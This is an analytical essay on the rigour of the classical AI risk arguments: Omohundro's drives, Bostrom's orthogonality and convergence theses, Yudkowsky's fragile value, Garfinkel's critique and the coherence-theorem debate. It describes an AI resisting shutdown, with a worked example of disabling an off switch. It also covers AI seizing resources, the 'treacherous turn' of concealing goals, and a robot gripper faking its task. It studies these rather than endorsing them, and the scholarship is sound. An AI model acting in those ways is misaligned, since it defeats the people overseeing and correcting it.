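# Whether the Classical AI Risk Arguments Were Ever Rigorous

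## The arguments, and what it would take for them to be rigorous

The classical arguments for AI risk are a small group of arguments that a sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence would probably be a disaster for humanity unless its builders took great care over its goals. Steve Omohundro, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom made most of them, mainly between 2008 and 2014. Omohundro is a computer scientist, and Yudkowsky wrote about AI and human reasoning on the blog Overcoming Bias. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the case its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence*. All three reasoned from what it is to be intelligent and to want something, rather than describing a machine that existed.

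Since about 2018, a number of readers, including several who work on AI safety, have asked whether that reasoning was ever precise or well supported. Ben Garfinkel's review of the whole case, between 2018 and 2020, is an early example. These readers often complain that the arguments are "not rigorous", which can mean several things. Which of these criticisms is fair depends a good deal on what Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote.

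### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI with a harmless goal can still be harmful. His example is a chess-playing robot that has been told nothing about survival or property. Unless its designers are very careful, he argued, it will resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources it was never given. He called these "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

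Omohundro's ten-minute talk from March 2008, which he published as a transcript (Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*), explains the reasoning behind each drive. A better algorithm improves everything the system does afterwards, so the system has reason to improve itself. A change to its goal would be a disaster by the standards of its current goal (a book-loving agent altered to want to burn books will burn them), so the system has reason to protect that goal. A chess-playing robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so it has reason to protect itself. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so the system has reason to acquire them, and it has no built-in concern for anyone hurt in the process.

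The argument depends heavily on that last clause, which is true of a robot that values only chess but false of one that also values not hurting people. The argument doesn't establish which kind people will build. Omohundro did allow three rather unusual exceptions to the drive to protect one's goal. One is an agent that benefits from openly adopting a taste for revenge, because the threat deters its enemies.

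### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom took over much of this material and split it into two claims, one about which goals an intelligent agent could have and one about what it would do to achieve them. Both claims depend on the distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. For someone who collects stamps out of love for them, having stamps is a final goal and getting the money to buy them is an instrumental one.

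The first claim is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012) wrote in *The Superintelligent Will* that "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle" go together with "more or less any final goal".

The hedge "more or less" covers some odd cases: a very stupid system may lack the memory for very complicated goals, and a clever one that badly wants to be stupid may not stay clever. "In principle" is a much larger qualification. Bostrom explained in a footnote that, under the thesis, most combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, but it does not follow that engineers could easily give a superintelligent agent any goal they liked. By "intelligence" he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, not wisdom or sensitivity to moral reasons.

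The second claim is the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom wrote that "several instrumental values can be identified" that are "convergent", meaning that attaining them would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". From this he inferred that these values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He listed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, and people can have a convergent instrumental goal without one. Filing a tax return, for example, is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies, but people don't have a drive to do it.

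### Yudkowsky on fragile value

Neither thesis tells us how bad it would be if the goal were only slightly wrong. Yudkowsky had taken that up in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. A future that lacks "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals", he wrote there, "will contain almost nothing of worth". (Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people revise their morals.)

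Yudkowsky's main illustration is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values, but no aversion to repetition, might find the single best experience available and replay it forever. Another of his imagined minds seeks the feeling of discovery or friendship and does not care whether it has discovered anything or helped anyone. His claim is weaker than people sometimes take it to be. He said explicitly that there is more than one human value whose omission alone would destroy all value, but that this is not true of every human value.

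### The paperclip maximizer

The standard example is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) credits it to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis implies that this AI could be far more intelligent than any human and still never come to see making paperclips as pointless. The convergence thesis implies that it would have reason to stay switched on and acquire more metal. It would harm people, without any malice, if they were in its way or if their atoms were useful to it.

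Economists have a standard model of an agent like this, the expected-utility maximizer. Its utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for the outcomes the agent prefers. Since outcomes are rarely certain, the agent calculates each option's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each outcome the option might lead to by that outcome's probability, then adding up the results. It always picks the option with the highest expected utility.

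Suppose a machine's utility is the number of paperclips it makes, and there is a 50% chance that its operators will switch it off tonight. If it stays on, it makes 1,000 more clips; if not, it makes none. Leaving the off switch alone therefore has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500. Disabling the switch uses up enough wire for 100 clips but guarantees the other 900, so the machine disables it. The calculation would be the same if the machine's utility were the number of digits of pi it computed, which makes this a simple example of instrumental convergence.

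The result is also easy to reverse. If the operators are only 5 per cent likely to use the switch, leaving it alone is worth 950, so the machine does that. If its utility function subtracts 1,000 for defying the operators, disabling the switch is worth −100. The result therefore holds only for some goals and situations, as Bostrom's wording allows.

A modest goal does not obviously limit an agent's use of resources. Bostrom considered an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check and recheck that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before. But if using resources has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop.

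Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, derived the pursuit of resources directly from the assumption that an advanced AI would maximize expected utility. In 2008, he had justified that assumption with the expected utility theorem of von Neumann and his successors, one of the coherence theorems whose meaning is disputed. Tarsney, who adopts the assumption in his own formal work, calls it "undeniably a substantive assumption", though one about how an agent chooses rather than what it wants.

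### From the theses to catastrophe

Orthogonality and convergence do not add up to a prediction of disaster. The full case runs roughly as follows:

1. Within a short time, a machine becomes so much more capable than people that they cannot stop it.
2. The machine pursues some final goal.
3. Its makers have failed to give it the right one.
4. For most wrong goals, the machine does better if it protects itself and takes resources, including those that people live on.
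5. So it takes them, and people die or lose control of the future.
6. What the machine builds instead is worth almost nothing.

Versions of the argument differ slightly. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz 2017) maps the book's central argument. In that map, the two theses and a premise about "superpower" jointly support a takeover, in which the machine has the means to bring every resource on Earth under its control. A 2012 chapter by Muehlhauser and Helm moves from an "intelligence explosion" to an AI too powerful to stop, and then to goals that differ from ours. Joe Carlsmith and others later rebuilt the case premise by premise. All these versions need premises beyond the two theses.

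The idea of a sudden jump in capability goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Bostrom (2014) quotes at length in *Superintelligence*. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than humans at all intellectual work could design a still better one, which could do the same. The jump matters because it removes the obvious remedies. If capability grew slowly and many systems had it, people could watch early machines go wrong and correct later ones, and rival systems might hold each other back. Bostrom's strongest claims about unlimited resource acquisition are about an agent with no serious rivals, and he allowed that competition between powerful agents might qualify those claims in ways "we do not currently fully comprehend".

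A jump may not be necessary. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) note in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, that AI systems might also gain power because there are very many copies of them or because people hand it over. But these are different arguments, and each needs its own support.

Both of Bostrom's theses are about agents that already have final goals, so the classical argument also has to assume that advanced AI will have them. Bales and colleagues say this assumption "may deserve further scrutiny" and cite two opposing views. Carlsmith thinks people will build systems with goals because they are useful, or that training will produce them without anyone intending it. Eric Drexler holds that advanced AI can do without goals in the relevant sense. If Drexler is right and developers take his advice to build AI that way, the classical argument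 won't apply to the systems they build.

Readers most often overestimate what orthogonality shows when they take it to support the claim that an AI's makers will fail to give it the values they intend. That a superintelligence could want paperclips gives us no reason to think anyone will build one that does. The argument needs what Tarsney calls alignment difficulty, the claim that it is hard to give an agent the values one intends, or at least hard to be confident of having done so before releasing it. Fragility of value supports this claim because it implies that only a narrow range of values would be good enough. The paperclip maximizer doesn't help much, since its goal misses human values altogether, whereas a real failure might involve values that are almost right, which is the case Yudkowsky's essay is about.

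### Proof or plausible case?

The three authors differed in how much they claimed for their arguments. Omohundro claimed the most. The abstract of his 2008 paper uses the word "shows", and in the talk he said he would argue that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system converges on the same basic design. He didn't think the point was difficult, either. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reports that his nine-year-old nephew understands it and can explain it to his friends, and he wonders why very clever people still dispute it.

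Yudkowsky was nearly as confident. He wrote that without the inheritance from human values, the future will "with very high probability" turn out dull and pointless. But he acknowledged that *Value is Fragile* does not contain the argument for this. He said that the full defence ran through 75 per cent of his posts on Overcoming Bias, and that he would assume his readers knew them and "just deliver the conclusion".

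Bostrom was the most guarded. He described his 2012 paper as "briefly arguing" for its two theses, and its conclusions are mostly negative. We "cannot blithely assume", he wrote, that a superintelligence will share our values, or that one whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi will leave us in peace. In a passage from *Superintelligence*, reproduced in a reader's collection, *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016), he says that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong" and that he placed every "might" and "probably" deliberately. He also thought that an intelligence explosion would deserve the most serious attention even if its probability were only "moderately small".

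So nobody was offering a proof of catastrophe. Bales and colleagues advise reading arguments of this kind as aiming at plausibility, which seems right, but the arguments are still open to criticism. A single counterexample can cast doubt on a claim about almost every system without undermining the weaker claim that "we cannot blithely assume." But the weaker claim is easy to defend because it rules out so little, and it can't establish a high probability of disaster without further support.

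### Four ways to fall short

A charge of "not rigorous" can mean at least four things. An argument may be guilty of one and innocent of the rest.

An argument may be invalid, meaning that its conclusion does not follow from its premises. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the word "implying" in Bostrom's convergence thesis on these grounds. The thesis moves from the claim that certain things would help an agent reach its goals, which Thorstad calls Goal Realization, to the claim that agents are likely to pursue those things, which he calls Goal Pursuit. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering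 humanity. The paperclip maximizer makes the gap between these claims hard to see, because by stipulation it has no other concerns to hold it back. One can repair an invalid argument by adding the missing premise, but one then has to defend that premise.

An argument's terms may also be so loose that nobody can tell whether its claims are true. It is unclear, for example, how wide a "wide range" of goals is. Just before Bostrom defines the convergence thesis, he writes that "almost any" intelligent agent is likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, but in the definition he writes "many". These claims are very different, and the difference is most of what matters for a forecast. It is also not obvious how to measure a range of goals when there are infinitely many of them. Tarsney tries to do it by imagining that an agent's utility function is drawn at random. When he wrote, seventeen years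 after Omohundro's paper, he found no satisfactory general formalization of the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal.

An argument may also give us little reason to believe its premises, even when they are clear and the conclusion follows from them. Bostrom remarks that a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. This claim is clear and matters a good deal to whether the makers fail, but he gives almost no argument for it in the 2012 paper. Yudkowsky's essay is open to the same complaint, though he says where the support is meant to be.

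Finally, the result may be sound in the abstract but irrelevant to the systems people build. Bales and colleagues take this worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Safety depends on the goals that future systems actually develop, and human intentions, technical limits and training methods will all constrain those goals. Instrumental convergence could hold for most conceivable goals but fail for the few that training tends to produce. Likewise, orthogonality could be true of possible minds in general but tell us little about the next one people build.

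More mathematics does not necessarily fix this, and it can make it worse. A theorem settles whether the conclusion follows, and the author has to define the terms to prove it. But the author also has to assume something definite about the agent and its surroundings. Tarsney points out that most existing theorems on power-seeking assume an agent that maximizes a discounted sum of rewards over time, and that one assumes a world divided into regions with fixed rules for how resources grow.

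## Ben Garfinkel's review of the whole case, 2018–2020

Ben Garfinkel was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford. *Superintelligence* got him interested in AI risk, and he initially found its main argument convincing. By 2018 he had doubts, which he explained at a London conference for effective altruists, who try to work out where their money and careers will do the most good. Many of them had moved into AI work or were considering it. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) told them that the published arguments were not decisive and that very few people had examined them closely.

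He made the case at much greater length in a podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers organization in the same movement. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published the transcript that July as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Garfinkel then took questions online in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, and some of the better objections to his views come from that thread.

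### A thin literature

Garfinkel's general complaint in the talk was that very little had been written for or against the case. It rested on Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky's essays and a handful of shorter pieces. Many people had dismissed it, but hardly any skeptical experts had gone through it point by point and written down where they thought it failed.

Most of it also predated the rise of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that, as he recalled, the chapter of *Superintelligence* on giving an AI its values has only about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal. He considered reinforcement learning the main route to advanced agents.

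He also objected that the arguments relied on "fuzzy, abstract concepts like optimization power or general intelligence or goals", and on toy thought experiments like the paperclip maximizer. He wasn't sure how much evidence these provide.

These complaints give grounds for suspicion before you read the argument, but they don't identify a mistake in it. Garfinkel knew that, because he had once set aside similar complaints for this reason. He defended such complaints with an analogy to Zeno's paradox, the ancient Greek argument that motion is impossible. Everyone could see that Zeno was wrong, and the argument has only three steps, but on Garfinkel's account nobody could clearly explain the error until about 1900, when mathematicians had the right concepts. An error in a longer argument with a less absurd conclusion could go unnoticed for a very long time.

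This is a fair reason for caution, but it applies to both sides. Garfinkel uses the words "goal" and "capability" throughout his own objections, and in the question thread he called "goal" an intrinsically fuzzy concept and was not optimistic about defining it more formally. His more specific objections therefore matter more.

### The brain in a box

Garfinkel thought that the classical arguments usually assume AI will develop in a particular way, which he called the "brain in a box" scenario, borrowing the phrase from Yudkowsky. In this scenario, AI systems do narrow jobs for years and don't change the world much. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, a single system emerges with roughly the abilities of a human mind, and soon afterwards it becomes vastly more intelligent than anyone.

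Bostrom and others had written a good deal about the jump from human-level AI to superintelligence. Garfinkel's complaint was about the earlier jump, from narrow systems to something like a human mind. He couldn't remember any passage in *Superintelligence* that directly compared that earlier jump with a more gradual path.

On a gradual path, AI systems take over more tasks each year and individual systems slowly become more general. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it may already be far better than people at most things, and many other very capable systems exist alongside it. Garfinkel also took seriously Eric Drexler's suggestion that specialized systems might keep doing most of the work and that very general ones might never matter much.

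If progress is gradual, people should see small failures before large ones. Garfinkel's example was a simulated robotic gripper that learned to put itself between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be handling the object. Researchers can learn from mistakes like this, and they can use the AI systems they already have to check new ones.

The usual reply, known as the "treacherous turn", is that a system whose goals differ from ours has reason to hide them until nobody can stop it, so we can't conclude anything from an absence of warnings. Garfinkel answered that with millions of systems in use, some would try to deceive people before they were good at it. He pointed out that children lie a lot even though adults often catch them. But he accepted that this answer gets weaker the faster AI advances, as does almost everything else he said about the benefits of gradual progress.

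So a lot depends on how likely a sudden jump is. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that he put the probability below 10%, which he called a "somewhat made up number". As a rough measure of such a jump, he mentioned AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion of a sudden leap to a year in which the economy grows by 50% or more. Garfinkel thought there was at least a one in three chance that economic and technological change would eventually become radically faster. If it did, he thought there was less than a 5% chance that the transition would take only about two years.

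Garfinkel knew of several arguments for a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He most wanted someone to develop the analogy with human evolution. Our ancestors achieved little for a very long time, and then, after relatively few genetic changes, humans went to the Moon. Yudkowsky had argued in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson that a single intellectual breakthrough might be enough to cause a jump. Others argued that if AI mostly needs about as much computation as a human brain uses, and we nearly have that much, then very capable systems must arrive soon, and therefore rather abruptly.

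None of these convinced him. He thought that AI progress came from many small improvements and gradually better computing, as Hanson had argued in 2008, and that technology in general tends to advance continuously. He also hadn't seen more than a page of writing that used the evolutionary analogy to argue for a jump. Some people told him he was too quick to discount arguments that nobody had written up.

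In the question thread, a reader called Elliot suggested that a lead of a few months might be enough for one system to pull ahead, and that several misaligned systems might be as dangerous as one. Garfinkel was unsure how large a lead would have to be, but he agreed with the second point. He wrote that he wouldn't count on several systems to balance each other out, any more than endangered gorillas should count on warring human communities to do so. He thought the main benefits of gradual progress were earlier awareness of the risks and the chance to learn by trial and error.

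### The cleaning robot

Garfinkel accepted the orthogonality thesis and thought it was a good answer to critics who say that anything really intelligent would know better than to make paperclips. But he rejected a picture of AI development that often comes with it, in which engineers make machines steadily more intelligent while somebody works out, as a separate project, what goals to give them. On this picture, the machines may get the wrong goals if they become superintelligent before anyone finishes the work on goals.

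His main counterexample is a robot that learns to clean a house, in simulation, by reinforcement learning. The programmer has to write a reward function, which is code that scores what the robot does. Suppose it gives a higher score for less dust. At first the robot moves more or less at random. As it improves, it starts ripping open couch cushions to get at the dust inside and throwing out valuable objects because they are dusty.

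Even if the programmer added a rule about which objects to throw away, the robot would probably still do something its owner hates, because it is very hard to write code that distinguishes trash from things the owner wants to keep. To get a robot anyone would want, the programmer needs another way to convey what good cleaning is. One method is for people to rate the robot's behavior while the system learns to predict their ratings. Another is for the system to watch a person clean and infer what that person cares about. People in AI alignment were already working on both.

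Garfinkel drew two conclusions from this. First, the deadline becomes much less pressing, because people can't build the useful machines until they make progress on giving machines the right goals. Second, a bad goal becomes apparent early. The programmer will notice the problem with the dust-minimizing robot well before it could take over the world and, Garfinkel added in the thread, probably before it can work a door knob.

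Garfinkel thought this entanglement of goals and capabilities was very common. The rules that programmers wrote into the chess computer Deep Blue made it act as if it was trying to win and also made it able to win. He admitted that goals and capabilities can be separated to some degree. He suspected that a minus sign in the right place would make Deep Blue try to lose, and that it might still be fairly good at losing.

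The example works well against the paperclip maximizer, but less well against subtler failures, because anyone can see a shredded couch. Garfinkel contrasted the robot with an AI that plans cities, where the drawbacks of a bad plan may be much harder to see. He described an "unhappy valley" in which alignment techniques are good enough to make the system appear to do what a city planner would do, but not good enough to make it actually do so, and nobody can tell. This is close to the case Yudkowsky had in mind in his essay on fragile value, in which a set of values is nearly right. Entanglement alone doesn't rule out such a case.

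One commenter argued that entanglement could even make things worse. If the process that makes a system capable also determines its goals, developers might know exactly which goals they want and still be unable to produce them. Garfinkel agreed that this was possible, but he thought no sane person would then deploy an obviously destructive system. He could think of two exceptions, a government that builds one as a doomsday deterrent and a group that wants to destroy humanity, but he considered both unlikely.

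Another commenter observed that companies often have no such incentive. The owner of a cleaning robot suffers when it goes wrong, but a company that runs a recommendation system, automated advertising or stock trading can profit from ignoring what its users or other investors want. This is probably the more serious problem for Garfinkel's argument, because a developer may notice a bad goal and still have little reason to fix it.

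### Learning what nobody can write down

The toy examples also suggest that human preferences are too complicated to state precisely, and therefore very hard to give to a machine. In his talk, Garfinkel replied that machine learning had already handled tasks for which no one can write down exact rules, such as recognizing a face or flying a helicopter. He didn't see why human preferences should be so different.

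He used the same point against about ten pages of *Superintelligence* where Bostrom describes harmless-sounding English commands, such as making people happy, that turn out terribly when a machine takes them literally. Garfinkel couldn't see how anyone would end up with such a machine. If it learned from examples of people carrying out requests, the people in the examples would be using common sense. If it learned from people's ratings, they would presumably rate absurdly literal behavior poorly.

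This is a good objection to the idea of a literal-minded machine. It doesn't settle whether a system that has learned what people want will act on that knowledge in every situation. Later evidence on learned values is relevant to that question.

### Open windows

Garfinkel objected to a step in the argument from instrumental convergence. In his reconstruction, the first premise is that most goals, if a system pursues them effectively enough, would lead it to do something appalling, such as harming people who might switch it off. The second is that we will eventually build systems that pursue goals very effectively. The conclusion is that there is a good chance one of them will do something appalling.

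He told Lempel and colleagues that this is a poor way to predict technology, and gave the example of airplane windows. If a plane has ten windows, each of which can be open or closed, only one of the 1,024 combinations has them all closed. Most possible ways of building the plane therefore leave at least one window open, but it would be a mistake to predict that airlines will fly with open windows.

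His other example was the room he was sitting in. There are far more ways for its contents to be in pieces than intact, so most possible preferences about how to arrange the matter in it would involve tearing everything up. Evolution didn't give him a preference like that. He accepted that the share of possible designs with a given property might have some predictive value, but he thought it also mattered how people would arrive at a design and whether that process favored harmless ones. He thought it would, because developers would see failures early and couldn't build anything very useful without getting its goals roughly right.

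The airplane example shows that the inference is invalid as it stands. It is less useful as a guide to AI, because engineers know what a closed window is and can check each one before takeoff. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether engineers can check an AI's goals in the same way. This step in the argument has also become part of a larger debate about counting possible goals.

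Lempel asked whether a small miss might be enough for disaster. Garfinkel doubted it, because small changes to a neural network's parameters don't usually produce radically different behavior, and a machine that kills people for their atoms seems very different from one that cleans a room. He said he was no expert on this, and mentioned that a newer argument, about mesa-optimization, might undermine his answer. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people use birth control and die for causes. Similarly, a machine might do well in training while pursuing some other goal that would only become visible in a new environment. Garfinkel said he didn't properly understand why this should happen. He expected that longer or more varied training might remove the problem, or that people would at least notice it in time.

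A reader called Ofer asked Garfinkel whether the old arguments fit machine learning so badly. A reinforcement learning agent, which maximizes a sum of rewards, is very close to the kind of agent Bostrom described. Ofer imagined Facebook using such an agent to choose what each user sees and rewarding it for keeping the user engaged. Garfinkel agreed that the convergence thesis applies to such agents, but thought the thesis alone only weakly suggests doom. The Facebook system's goal would be to prolong a single browsing session, so it would have no long-term objective to protect.

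Ofer replied that Facebook would want its system to plan further ahead. A horrible post might keep someone arguing for hours and then drive them off the site for months, and Facebook would lose money if its system didn't account for those months. This is a good reply to Garfinkel's point about short sessions because it identifies a commercial reason to build systems with longer planning horizons.

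### Justification drift

Garfinkel ended his talk by warning that if people in the community stay just as interested in AI while their reasons keep changing, they may be reasoning toward a conclusion they already want. He called this "justification drift" and compared it to a check engine light, a sign that something may be wrong. When someone asked whether he had seen it happen, he gave himself as an example. He had started out worried about AI accidents that destroy humanity's future, and now gave relatively more weight to AI making the world less stable. He also knew technical researchers who had dropped the intelligence explosion from their arguments but were still worried about catastrophe.

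In a 2019 essay, *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Tom Adamczewski described how the published arguments had changed. The case in *Superintelligence* combined misaligned goals with a sudden jump in capability. Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace had since argued for concern about misaligned goals without assuming a sudden jump, while others wrote about misuse, war between great powers and competition that gradually erodes human values.

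In another 2019 piece, *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo distinguished six arguments, ranging from the danger of machines that maximize something to the simple point that AI will have large effects. He thought that having so many arguments for one conclusion was weak evidence against their quality, for much the same reason as Garfinkel. But he added that a complicated subject might naturally produce several lines of thought.

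Neither piece shows that anyone was rationalizing, which would require the same people to have kept the conclusion while replacing their reasons. In the question thread, one commenter doubted that many people had done this. The commenter remembered the main views already being around in 2016, and thought most people with a considered position in 2017 still held it. In the commenter's view, the emphasis had changed more than the substance, because newer people had joined and some researchers, including Christiano, were publicly explaining concerns they might always have had. Another commenter said Garfinkel's memory matched their own experience better.

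Garfinkel still thought something had gone wrong. He remembered people debating whether a machine learning PhD would take too long to be useful, because advanced AI might arrive first. Opinion had since become less gloomy, but he couldn't find enough new evidence to explain the change. People could have made many of the arguments for gradual progress more than ten years earlier, and some had. Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, objected that he and others had pointed out problems with the classical arguments long before, and Garfinkel agreed that he hadn't been the first.

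Garfinkel's own case is weaker evidence of drift than he suggested. He told Lempel and colleagues that his estimate of the chance of an existential accident had fallen roughly tenfold. His concern about other dangers had risen, but not enough to offset this. Someone who was only looking for new reasons to hold the same view would not have become so much less worried.

### True, but not enough

The most sympathetic criticism in the thread was that Garfinkel had been too hard on the old arguments. One commenter held that the claims about orthogonality, instrumental convergence and eventually rapid progress are all correct, and that any argument for AI risk needs them. The commenter thought people had gone wrong by treating these abstract claims as descriptions of how a particular machine would behave, when they were only the start of an argument that needed further premises. The commenter compared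 this to the early stage of a new science, when a vague picture comes first and the details later.

Garfinkel agreed with much of this. He didn't think the orthogonality thesis or the convergence thesis was false as usually stated. He objected that they are "not nearly sufficient to establish a high level of risk", although many presentations had treated them as nearly sufficient. He made an exception for the premise that progress will be sudden. If growth is unlikely to speed up abruptly and in one place, the classical case has a false premise in addition to the gap in its reasoning.

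Garfinkel also thought the core of the case had some truth to it. If we build systems more powerful than we are, and their goals differ from ours, we may be unable to stop them, and it might be hard to rule out subtle but important differences in goals. This version of the case doesn't require a sudden jump in AI capabilities, but Garfinkel was unsure whether anyone could make it rigorous.

In the interview he compared himself to someone who reads a mathematical proof and finds a doubtful assumption and some missing steps. The theorem might still be true, and someone might be able to repair the proof. When a reader asked for an estimate, he put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.1% and 1%. He believed this was low for someone in the field, but "more than high enough to justify a lot of work and concern".

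Garfinkel still wanted more research on AI safety. In 2018 he had estimated that fewer than a hundred people were working on the technical or governance problems with the very long term in mind. He was happy to recommend the field to machine learning researchers interested in it, though he wouldn't have urged a biologist drawn to pandemic prevention to switch. At the end of the interview he added that the 2017 film *The Boss Baby* had cost more to make and market than anyone had ever spent on long-term AI safety and governance research. He thought the field deserved at least five times what the film had cost.

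## Does maximizing expected utility make an AI goal-directed?

Garfinkel thought "goal" was a fuzzy concept and wasn't hopeful about making it precise. Expected utility theory looks like a way around this problem. If every sufficiently intelligent machine ends up maximizing expected utility, then we know that it will have something like a goal before we know anything about how people will build it. The argument for this is called the coherence argument, and its critics reconstruct it roughly as follows:

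1. An agent whose choices are inconsistent will sometimes give up things it wants and get nothing in return.
2. A very advanced AI won't do this in any way that people can notice, so its choices will look consistent to us.
3. An agent with consistent choices acts as if it is maximizing the expected value of some utility function.
4. An agent like that is goal-directed, meaning that it acts to bring about certain outcomes across varied circumstances. It is dangerous if its goals differ from ours.

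In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem establishes the connection between inconsistency, avoidable losses and expected utility that this argument depends on. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had raised a different objection in 2018, accepting the first three steps but rejecting the fourth.

### Pizzas, livers and taxis

Yudkowsky gave his own version of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He imagines someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. This person is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. They then swap the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom, both for free. They end up with the slice they started with and a penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because keeping the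 first slice would have been strictly better.

The same reasoning can assign numbers to what someone values. Suppose a hospital administrator has $100 million, wants to save as many lives as possible, and doesn't care about money for its own sake. If he spends $1 million on a liver that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could have saved more lives with the same money. If no such change to his spending would save more lives, he is acting as if he put a consistent price on a life, perhaps $500,000, even if he refuses to think of one.

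The Allais paradox is a well-known result in psychology about choices that involve probabilities. Most people say they would prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both answers. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first answer means that the utility of $1 million is more than 0.9 times the utility of $5 million. The second means that half the utility of $1 million is less than 0.45 times the utility of $5 million, so the utility of $1 million is less than 0.9 times the utility of $5 million, which contradicts the first.

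Yudkowsky uses a coin and a switch to show how this can lose you money. If the coin lands heads, you get nothing. If it lands tails, the switch determines whether you get the certain million or the 90% gamble. Before the toss, you pay a penny to set the switch to the gamble. After the coin lands tails, you pay another penny to set it back.

Yudkowsky says several times that none of this determines what anyone should want. He also describes his examples only as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist. He concludes, fairly cautiously, that if we can't see an advanced machine running in circles, probabilities and utilities are the obvious default for describing, at least approximately, how it will look to us.

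Another of his pieces, Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, uses an example from Omohundro to explain why we should expect an advanced machine not to act on circular preferences. An agent prefers San Jose to San Francisco, Berkeley to San Jose, and San Francisco to Berkeley. Starting in San Francisco, it pays $50 for a taxi to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, so it has spent $150 to end up where it started. The agent may notice this and change itself, or its programmers may notice and change it. A process strong enough to produce a very capable agent should remove any waste that a human could predict, since the agent could easily find such waste too.

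Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions, since someone might get a powerful system by running known algorithms on an enormous amount of hardware and then prevent it from modifying itself. He advised against making coherence a "load bearing premise" of a plan for building AI safely.

Neither piece quite says that coherence makes an AI goal-directed in the dangerous sense. Shah was responding to what he thought readers took from them and from a talk in which Yudkowsky presents similar material. According to Shah, the talk does state that the AI's programmers have given it "objects of concern", but it is easy to miss that this is an assumption.

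### The twitching robot

Shah's main example is a robot that only twitches. Suppose it can either twitch or stay still at each of three time steps, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible histories, and it twitches, stays still, and then twitches again. We can define a utility function that gives this history a value of 1 and the other seven a value of 0. At the first step, twitching has the higher expected utility because it keeps the valuable history possible, while staying still rules it out. The same reasoning applies to staying still at the second step and twitching at the third, so the robot maximizes expected utility.

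We could do this for any of the eight histories, so knowing that the robot maximizes some utility function doesn't rule any of them out or help us predict what the robot will do. After the first two steps, twitching would maximize one utility function and staying still would maximize another, and we can't tell which function to attribute to the robot until we see what it does next.

The trick also works for a robot that reacts to its surroundings. In Shah's general version, the robot gets one point each time it does what its program would make it do, given everything that has happened so far. Over three steps it scores 3, and a robot that departs from the program scores less.

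A machine that wanted to twitch as much as possible might be dangerous, because it would have a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. Shah's robot has no such goal. It could be a random number generator that drives some motors. If it breaks down at the second step, we just assign a value of 1 to the history in which it does.

Shah argued that this robot is relevant to superintelligence even though it looks stupid, because it might contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on what it does. He agreed that nobody would build such a robot, but the coherence argument was supposed to work without relying on facts about what people would build.

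Shah later gave another reason to doubt step 4. Most of the axioms of expected utility theory are about gambles, so they barely constrain an AI in a world where it can predict everything with certainty. The only remaining requirement is that if the AI chooses A over B and B over C, it also chooses A over C. If a superintelligence would be dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous in that one too, and it would be very odd if a rule about ranking options were enough to show that.

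On Shah's view, the theorem is about how to describe choices compactly. We could describe someone's preferences over the eight histories by going through all 28 pairs and saying which history they would choose from each. If their preferences are consistent, we can give each history a number instead. The danger depends on which histories get the high numbers, and the theorem doesn't determine that.

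### What counts as an outcome

Several readers objected that no one had in mind a utility function like Shah's, which assigns values to whole histories. They argued that the function should assign values to states of the world, because Yudkowsky's examples are about having a slice of pizza or being in a city.

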